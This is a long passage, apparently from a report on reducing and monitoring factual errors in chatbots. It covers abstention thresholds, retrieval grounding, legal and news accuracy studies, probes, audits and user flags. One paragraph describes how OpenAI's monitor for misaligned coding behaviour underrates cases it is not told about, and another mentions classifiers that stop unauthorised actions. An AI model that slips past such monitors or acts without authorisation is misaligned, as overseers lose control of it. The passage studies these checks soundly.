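With a usable confidence score, a developer can have separate software withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. Each threshold gives an answer rate and an error rate among the answers that users see. Plotting these two rates across thresholds gives a curve, on which the error rate normally falls as the answer rate falls. A model trained to abstain appears as a single point on the same plot.

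Comparing the accuracy of two models can mislead if they answer different shares of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. The paper therefore compares methods at equal answer rates.

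Their own method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly and leaves abstention to a separate confidence estimator. They compared it with R-Tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average share of given answers that were wrong, with a probe as the estimator. Each row uses the answer rates of the method it names.

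| Abstention training | Its error rate | Probe on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, no reward for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Against three versions of TruthRL, it had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average, but the whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse.

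Zhang and colleagues also examined why TruthRL did better than selective answering on the original model. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and semantic entropy did equally well at choosing which answers to withhold. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary training can also achieve.

TAPS gives developers a practical way to control how often a model answers, because they can change its threshold in a moment. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, by contrast, moved its answer rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Zhang and colleagues connect this small effect to the collapse that Che and colleagues described. However, on questions about obscure subjects, TAPS with Qwen3-8B withheld four in five answers, and a quarter of those it gave were still wrong.

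### Errors that pass the threshold

Like abstention training, these methods tend to miss falsehoods that a model states with high confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 at separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92, so the network's activity contained some information about these errors that could not be found by comparing repeated answers.

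Models can also be confidently wrong on questions they otherwise answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt but not the question. They report high-certainty wrong answers in 9 to 43% of cases. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but disproportionately badly on these high-certainty errors.

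Conflicting sources cause a failure resembling the MacIsaac error. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a filter that combined agreement among three answers, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. GPT-4o should have abstained on ten questions with contradictory sources, but it kept choosing one side, and the filter let seven answers through. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten, though it also declined one of ten questions it could have answered. This was a tiny test of an old model.

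A threshold that works for one kind of question may also fail for another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's highest confidence level was off by less than one point on proof exercises. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was about 16 points overconfident on Sánchez's documents. After training on trivia, Xi and colleagues' probe could still rank answers to maths problems, but its percentages were no longer accurate. Developers therefore have to check a threshold against labelled answers for each kind of question they care about. If 95 of 100 labelled answers are right, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about four points either way.

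The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the method. If the hypothetical system that gives 500 million answers a day generated ten extra answers per question, it would produce 5 billion more a day. A company could generate extra answers only for questions about health or law, or use a probe, which adds almost no computation once it is trained. Outside developers who reach a model only through its text interface cannot use probes, so they have to choose between asking the model to state its confidence as a number and generating repeated answers, which takes much more computation.

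### How readers respond to hedges

A low confidence score shown to a user prevents harm only if the user reacts to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with 210 people, who read records of a worker placing puzzle pieces on instruction and judged whether the worker had placed a piece correctly. The table shows how often they accepted wrong moves.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted |
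|---|---|
| A generic message | 78.3% |
| A description of the move | 57.1% |
| A message with hedges | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 30.1% |
| Hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% |

Hedging worked almost as well as seeing the board, and it also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people accepted half of the wrong moves and showed no similar improvement in telling the two apart. Only 42 people saw that version, but it is the closest to what a real product could offer. The task was a puzzle, and people may respond differently to hedged advice about a drug dose.

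The form of a warning also affects how people respond to it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on each token agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked on larger units of meaning. Very detailed marking may therefore reassure readers instead of prompting them to check the AI's answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Among ten answers marked 80%, a user can expect two to be false but can't tell which two without looking them up.

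## Tying answers to sources

Grounding means that software, rather than the user, finds documents when a question arrives, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. It helps with facts that the model never learned or that changed after training, and its citations show readers where to check the answer. It also adds several new ways for errors to occur.

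### One question, step by step

Researchers from Stanford and Yale asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant that LexisNexis sells to lawyers, when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022, when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Lexis+ AI presented it as current law and linked to a real case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, use the answer to show how such a system fails. A grounded system goes through roughly these steps:

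1. Deciding to search. A legal research tool exists to search, but a general chatbot chooses. If it doesn't search, it answers from parametric knowledge, which would contain only the old law if training ended before the ruling.
2. Writing the query. The system condenses the question into search terms and may drop a detail that matters, such as the state or the year.
3. Retrieval. The search engine returns documents with similar wording, which may come from the wrong court or the wrong decade. Asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI found a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.
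4. Selecting passages. Software keeps the excerpts that look most relevant. In the abortion example, the answer relied on a description of *Casey* in a later case that is still good law.
5. Writing. The model may misread a passage or add something that isn't in it. Westlaw's assistant, a competing product, reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. It also attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph that they do not contain.
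6. Citing. The link may lead to a document that exists but doesn't support the claim.
7. Checking, which many systems skip. A second model compares each claim with its source. This could catch the invented bankruptcy paragraph. It would probably pass the abortion answer, which followed its source.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links open real documents.

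### Whether the model searches at all

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Searching has become more common on all four platforms, but over the whole collection ChatGPT searched for only about 6% of its replies and Claude for less than 3%. Many of the replies written without a search presumably needed no outside facts, but grounding could not have prevented any false statements they contained. ChatGPT searched more often for questions about travel than for questions about health, where a false answer can do more damage.

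Models differ widely in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Developers can partly change this with instructions. Giving o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat reduced its searches from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

The researchers then reran the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search switched off. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of each answer on a scale up to 5.

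| Model | Prompts it searched for | Score with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Three models scored at least half a point higher with search, and Claude scored slightly lower. Each model searched on a different set of prompts, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Amani and colleagues read the last column as a sign that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. Those prompts may also have been easier, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include runs of them with search on. The judge's scores came within one point of human ratings only 67 to 77% of the time.

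### How much searching helps

A second comparison, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), measured failure rates in 950 conversations with each model about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. It asked for a citation with every factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it. The rate is the share of claims that failed, except in programming, where graders judged whole answers. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or if the source did not contain what the model attributed to it, so a true claim with a bad reference also failed.

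Search thus roughly halved the failures, as browsing did in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2, although Fan and colleagues' questions were far harder. Little room for improvement remains on short questions with a published answer, because GPT-5-thinking with search already gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right and about 3% of that test's reference answers are wrong.

The remaining errors are mostly misreadings of sources. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking that the paper exists would not catch this error. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as the models built on their own earlier mistakes.

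### What the FACTS scores measure

Google's FACTS suite tests knowledge, searching and reading separately (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). It also has a fourth test, on images, which the table leaves out.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as right | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,884 questions, many of which need several linked facts, and the Brave search engine | A short answer that matches the reference | 63.9 | 83.8 |
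| Parametric | 2,104 trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, and no tools | A short answer that matches the reference | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| Grounding | A document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request about it | A long answer that meets the request and adds nothing unsupported | 74.2 | 69.0 |

One Search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. A Parametric question asks who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Because the two tests use different questions, the gap between 83.8 and 76.4 does not measure how much search helps. An answer fails the Grounding test if it sidesteps the request or if it contains one unsupported claim, however long it is, so a score of 69.0 does not mean that 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims lacked support.

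The change between the two Gemini models is more informative. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlighted that the newer model made 55% fewer errors when using search (Search) and 35% fewer when answering from memory (Parametric). But its failures rose by a fifth on Grounding, which tests whether a model stays within a document when told to. The size of that increase is uncertain because the models that grade the answers make mistakes. On 320 labelled answers, none of the grading models that Cheng and colleagues tried was right more than 81% of the time.

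The Search ranking also counts only right answers, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 4.4% of the questions and got about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus abstained on 16.9% and got about 10% wrong, but scored more than ten points lower.

*AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores on Search (85.6) and Parametric (78.9), and GPT-5.2 had the highest score on Grounding (76.2). The best Grounding score had risen only two points since December. These results predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

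### Lawyers and journalists check the answers

Benchmarks use automatic graders and, usually, bare models. Two field studies had professionals read what finished products wrote.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they could not choose questions afterward that made the tools look bad. They put the questions to three products in spring 2024 and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper source.

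Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Among complete answers, about a fifth from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, as were nearly half from each of the other two tools.

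All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Westlaw's assistant and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. The tested versions are now out of date, and LexisNexis had released a new one before the paper came out, so the rates are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use today. The kinds of error are harder to dismiss. The tools confused what a litigant argued with what the court decided, and relied on rulings that higher courts had reversed. Better retrieval would not have fixed these mistakes in reading.

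For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

That figure, often the one people remember, isn't an error rate, because it also includes missing context and opinion presented as fact. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, and significant sourcing problems affected 31%. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing total, with a rate of 72%, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do and which may have led to some awkward citations. The raters worked for organisations with a stake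 in how chatbots treat their journalism.

Errors from several steps can combine in a single answer. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a comic segment from Radio France as evidence, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the material.

The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% of all questions.

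### When a few passages are worse than none

Grounding itself may be one reason for the missing refusals. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Suppose somebody asks which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN as the laboratory is sufficient.

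Models abstained less once they had passages to work from:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Grounding is partly meant to make a model decline less often, since it should answer once it has found the answer. The harm comes when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues suspect that any related text raises a model's confidence. If so, a lab that has trained a model to abstain could lose much of the benefit by connecting it to a search engine that returns related passages that lack the answer.

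A second model can judge whether the passages are sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this correctly for 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases. But abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many good answers, because the large models were still right on 35 to 62% of such questions. Sometimes they already knew the answer, found the one fact they were missing in a passage, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

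Joren and colleagues therefore feed the sufficiency judgment and the answering model's confidence into a small statistical model. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold set by the developer. Compared with using confidence alone at the same answer rate, this made a larger share of the given answers correct. The largest gains ranged from 2 to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. On one hard question set, the method did not help Gemma, because Gemma was so rarely right.

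A system can also search again when its sources are insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which the sufficiency check identifies what is missing and prompts another search. For example, if a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds only the medication and diet, the system searches again for words such as "rashes". It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, and a hospital would want to know the proportion of each.

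*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models as "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write a report with citations. As the agents searched more, their citations became less accurate, although the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. A reader who only checked that the links opened would therefore miss the inaccurate citations.

Citations fail more often on some tasks than on others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% of the citations from OpenAI's research agent supported the associated claim, as did 94% of those from Claude with search. On another benchmark, built from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

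### What it costs and which errors it reaches

Models in the FACTS Search test averaged three to five searches per question. At that rate, the hypothetical service with 500 million answers a day would run about 2 billion searches a day. Searches that depend on earlier results also have to wait for them. Claude's app sent one query at a time, while the other three platforms sent several at once.

The model then has to read what the search returns, and developers pay for every token. More text soon stops helping. In Joren and colleagues' data, extending the passages from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely changed how many questions they had enough information to answer. Irrelevant text can even do harm. Sánchez found that extra documents made GPT-5.6 Sol more overconfident.

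Checking claims after an answer is written is fairly cheap per answer. Fan and colleagues' grader fetched the full text of cited sources, including PDFs, and agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. Search fees for about 120 claims in ten answers came to $0.11, not including the cost of running the grading model. Two annotators needed around ten hours for the same material. At about a cent per answer, search fees alone would cost the hypothetical service $5 million a day, so a company might reserve the check for questions about health, law or named people.

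Somebody also has to maintain the sources. More than 650 lawyers write and edit the Thomson Reuters articles that Ask Practical Law AI draws on, but even this collection was too narrow for most of Magesh and colleagues' questions.

Grounding addresses errors that the measures in earlier sections mostly miss. These are falsehoods that a model generates with high confidence because they used to be true or because its training text repeated them. Grounding works best when a fact is settled and widely published. In the news study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing.

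Coverage is poor for facts that nobody has published, such as whether an obscure private person has a clean record, and passages about other people may appear instead. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, pages about two people with the same name are sufficient only if they also show which one the question means. A good check for sufficiency could therefore have flagged an answer that merged two men called MacIsaac.

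Wrong, satirical and planted pages are harder to guard against, because an answer can repeat their false claims even when every later step works perfectly. The definition of sufficiency deliberately counts a passage as sufficient even if the answer it contains is incorrect, since the system has no true answer to compare it with. A claim-by-claim check would also pass a false claim that a planted page supports. The defence therefore has to come earlier, in the choice of sources. Restricting retrieval to vetted documents keeps planted pages out, but it leaves more questions unanswered, as it did for Ask Practical Law AI.

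## Watching for errors after release

Some false answers get past every measure described so far, and a company can find them only by examining what its released system writes. Monitoring means looking for errors that nobody has complained about. For example, a company might grade a random sample of answers every night and find that its chatbot has begun to confuse two drugs. Investigating the confusion after a pharmacist reports it is complaint handling, and by then somebody has already read the false answer and may have acted on it.

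| Signal | What it covers | Who sees the result | When | Can it stop an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | A sample of production traffic | The company | After the user has read the answer | No |
| Probe inside the model | Every answer, word by word | Software, and the user if it displays a warning | While the model writes | Yes |
| User flag | Answers that a user recognises as wrong | The company | After the user has noticed | No |
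| Outside audit | Answers to questions the auditor prepared | The public | Weeks after the test | No |

### Grading a sample of conversations

A grader with web access can check answers given to real users claim by claim, just as it checks test answers. This works well for common errors. If 5% of a chatbot's answers normally contain a major error, checking a random sample of 10,000 answers a day would reveal a rise to 6% by the next day.

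Rare faults are harder to detect. A fault that affects 1 answer in 100,000 would appear in that sample about once every ten days. In that time, users of the hypothetical service with 500 million answers a day would receive 50,000 false answers. The single example in the sample would be among some 5,000 other faulty answers, so the company might not notice that it belonged to a pattern.

A monitor can also underrate kinds of error that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this with a monitor for misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.5's coding work inside the company. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took cases rated 3, removed the description of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half at 3, so most would probably not have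 reached a reviewer. A factual monitor instructed to look for wrong doses and dates might similarly underrate a biography that mixes up two people.

### Probes that check each word

Looking up every claim takes too long to do before the user reads an answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to estimate, for each token a model writes, the chance that it belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. They built the probes in three steps:

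1. Open models wrote long answers about general topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or unsupported.
3. The researchers trained a probe to predict these labels from activity in one of the model's last layers.

They also trained a stronger version, called a LoRA probe, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model itself. The table shows the share of invented details that each method caught in Llama-3.3-70B's answers, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine details. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, did worse throughout.

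| Kind of answer | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long health answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

Labelling errors limit how reliable these figures are. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

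A probe can stop an answer midway. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by replacing an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, a larger share of the model's answers were correct, but meaningfully reducing the false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this impractical for products whose users expect answers to be both accurate and helpful.

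The probes are also designed to detect invented details, which are absent in a case like MacIsaac's. He and the other man's convictions were real, and only the link between them was false. Obeso and colleagues name such false relationships as the main gap in their method, along with answers that contradict a supplied document. The probes did detect many wrong answers to maths problems, which were not in their training data, so they may respond to a broader sign of error than the labels describe.

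Developers without access to a model's internal activity could run its output through a second, open model and attach the probe to that model. In the experiments, this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. However, the second model has to process the whole text, and the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge needed to check a large one.

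### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's claims are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 18 of the 20 false ones and 49 of the 980 true ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

In general, if a share *b* of claims is false, and the detector flags a share *c* of false claims and a share *f* of true ones, then

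share of flags that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

The share falls as models become more accurate. The table compares the hypothetical detector with one that performs like the LoRA probe on long factual answers, catching 72% with 10% false alarms. The last row uses the rate of wrong claims that Aigazine reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

| Claims that are false | Flags that are right: 90% caught, 5% false alarms | Flags that are right: 72% caught, 10% false alarms |
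|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 44% |
| 2% | 27% | 13% |
| 0.8% | 13% | 5% |

At these rates, blocking flagged answers would withhold many that are entirely true. If every answer contains eight claims, and errors and false alarms occur independently, about 149 of 1,000 answers contain a false claim. Withholding every flagged answer would stop about 140 of these, along with about 286 answers in which everything was true. Blocking therefore makes sense only where a false answer does much more damage than a missing one, or where the false-alarm rate is far lower. When 2% of claims are false, at least half the flags are right only if the detector flags no more than about 1.8% of true claims.

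A warning is less disruptive to the user than a withheld answer, since a reader can check a marked date and carry on. But about three in four warnings would be on true claims, and people may learn to ignore them. The unmarked claims would be much safer than before, with 2 in 933 false, or about 0.2%. Readers would usually be right to trust an unmarked claim, but that trust would do harm if one of the two false claims were a drug dose.

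An imperfect detector is most useful for guiding human review. To find 18 false claims, a reviewer would have to read about 900 claims chosen at random, but only 67 flagged ones. At five minutes each, checking the flagged claims would still take more than five hours for every 1,000 claims screened. The hypothetical service would produce around 268 million flags a day, so people could review only a tiny sample of them.

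A company could instead pass the flagged claims to a slower automated check with web access. If this second check had the same error rates as the first, and made its mistakes independently, it would keep the flags on about 16 false claims and 2 or 3 true ones. About 87% of the remaining flags would be right, but the two checks together would miss 4 of the 20 false claims, while the detector alone missed 2. The web check would run on only 7% of claims. In practice the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because obscure facts are difficult for both.

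To count errors, a company doesn't need most flags to be right. If it knows the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it can work backwards from the 6.7% of claims flagged to the 2% that are false:

b = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company thought that rate was 4% instead of 5%, it would conclude that about 3.1% of claims were false.

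### How user flags become tests

OpenAI tests later models by replaying conversations in which users marked an answer as wrong. For both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it checks whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. In other recent documents, it reports the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim.

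| New model | Compared with | False claims | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false | 18% less likely |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct | 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | Shown only in a chart |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not among the two measures | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |

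Astra was also significantly less likely than Sol to repeat the flagged errors. Both improvements were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. OpenAI later reported the same pattern for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The 37.3% figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT. The announcement also reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It doesn't make clear whether the number of false claims fell by these percentages or their share of all claims did. The difference matters because a model that makes fewer claims will usually make fewer false ones, and OpenAI advertises the new model's answers as tighter.

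OpenAI described the change as fewer false claims in its GPT-5.4 announcement, but as more correct claims in the GPT-5.5 card. Taken literally, the card's 23% increase means that GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right on these conversations, since any higher share would exceed 100% after rising by 23%. OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which would be a much smaller improvement.

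OpenAI chose conversations especially likely to cause hallucinations, so, as it warns, none of these results describes ordinary use. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds a set of high-stakes questions and a set of prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. The second set is closer to everyday use, though it leaves out conversations that contain few facts.

A test made of an older model's failures should also give any newer model a small advantage, as Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5*. In an extreme example, two models each always fail on 10% of questions, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model would be wrong every time and the new one 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the advantage smaller. The advantage also depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from the older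 model.

Another risk is that a company trains a model on the same conversations it later uses for testing. OpenAI used flagged answers to improve GPT-4, and it doesn't say in the hallucination sections of its newer cards whether it keeps the test conversations out of training. If it trains on them, a new model could score well by learning those particular corrections.

### Audits of released chatbots

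Outsiders can test publicly available chatbots by questioning them, though they cannot sample other users' private conversations. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, keeps a catalogue of provably false claims and asks leading chatbots about them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

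Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to two changes companies had made in the meantime. Their chatbots declined fewer prompts and could search the web, which made them more useful for some questions but also exposed them to planted falsehoods. The chatbot from the AI search company Perplexity had debunked every claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half of them, according to The Decoder.

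The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This isn't strong evidence of improvement since August 2025, because the audit uses claims in the news at the time, and some are harder to recognise than others. The scores for individual chatbots are also imprecise. Gemini's 16.67% in August 2025 is consistent with 5 failures in 30 answers. If that was the count, one more failure would have raised it to 20%.

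An audit's results also depend on the languages it covers and its scoring rules. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. It counted both non-responses and false claims as failures, so a chatbot got no credit for abstaining instead of making a false claim.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a test of 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the test covered six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did less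 well, though this varied by product.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published its fact checks. Publishing a correction therefore does not reliably correct chatbots' answers, even though many chatbots can search the web.

The public learns of these results with some delay. NewsGuard published its January results on 25 February and its May results on 8 June. It also withheld individual chatbots' scores until September 2025, so for the first year readers could not use the audit to choose a more accurate chatbot.

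### Errors that nobody reports

Users flag only the errors they notice. Someone who runs faulty code learns within seconds that it doesn't work, while someone who receives false reassurance about a symptom may not find out until they are in hospital. Flags therefore probably overrepresent errors that are quick to check, which are often not the most dangerous ones. Some flags will also be mistaken, because people object to true statements they don't believe.

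Suppose users notice one false answer in ten and flag one in twenty of those they notice. The fault in the earlier example, which produces 5,000 false answers a day, would then generate 25 flags a day. A fault that produces 50 a day would generate one flag every four days, which would be easy to miss among flags about other things.

People described falsely in someone else's conversation are in the worst position because they never see the answer and cannot flag it, and the user who asked usually has no reason to doubt it. MacIsaac learned of the error about him because the people who read it cancelled a concert. He might never have known if they had quietly booked another musician.

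Graders and probes can catch errors about third parties because they don't depend on anyone noticing the error. Like replay, though, a grader can do little if software has removed the person's name. A probe works before any such removal, but Obeso and colleagues' method tends to miss false links between two real people. Audits rarely help, because fact-checkers choose claims that have already spread widely, and few private individuals are the subject of such a claim.

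### Computing, privacy and staff

A simple probe costs little to run but more to train, because labeling thousands of answers requires paid web searches. However, Obeso and colleagues found that labels from one model's answers also worked for another model. Graders cost more to run than probes. At the HalluHard study's rate of about a cent per answer, search fees for a daily sample of 10,000 answers would be about $100.

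Graders also need access to what people wrote, including questions about their illnesses and legal troubles. OpenAI offers some business customers Zero Data Retention, which would leave no stored conversations for a grader to sample later. OpenAI is also testing Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safety monitoring while preserving customers' privacy. A probe could be less intrusive, because a company could keep the score and discard the text.

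### What OpenAI discloses about monitoring

OpenAI runs live monitoring that can interrupt a released model, but it describes this as protection against unauthorised actions. Whenever Astra uses tools, a set of classifiers checks its reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI says in the system card that this comes "with significant compute cost" and acknowledges in the launch announcement that the checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It has evidently decided that the danger justifies the extra compute and the interruptions.

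The documents contain much less about monitoring for false statements. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI promises to continue monitoring disallowed content after launch and reports that it checked responses about self-harm and mental health during online experiments. The card's section on hallucinations describes only tests on selected prompts and includes no promise to monitor after launch. The Deployment Simulation study comes closest to providing a factual error rate from live traffic. In that study, OpenAI graded real GPT-5.4 conversations for facts that the model's own reasoning contradicted. OpenAI may well track false claims more broadly without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents how often it checks, how large its samples are, or how quickly it would notice a new fault.

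## Repairing errors after an incident

When someone reports a harmful false statement, the company's possible repairs range from blocking one name to retraining the model. The table orders these repairs roughly by how deep in the system they act.

| Repair | Usual speed | What it reaches | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
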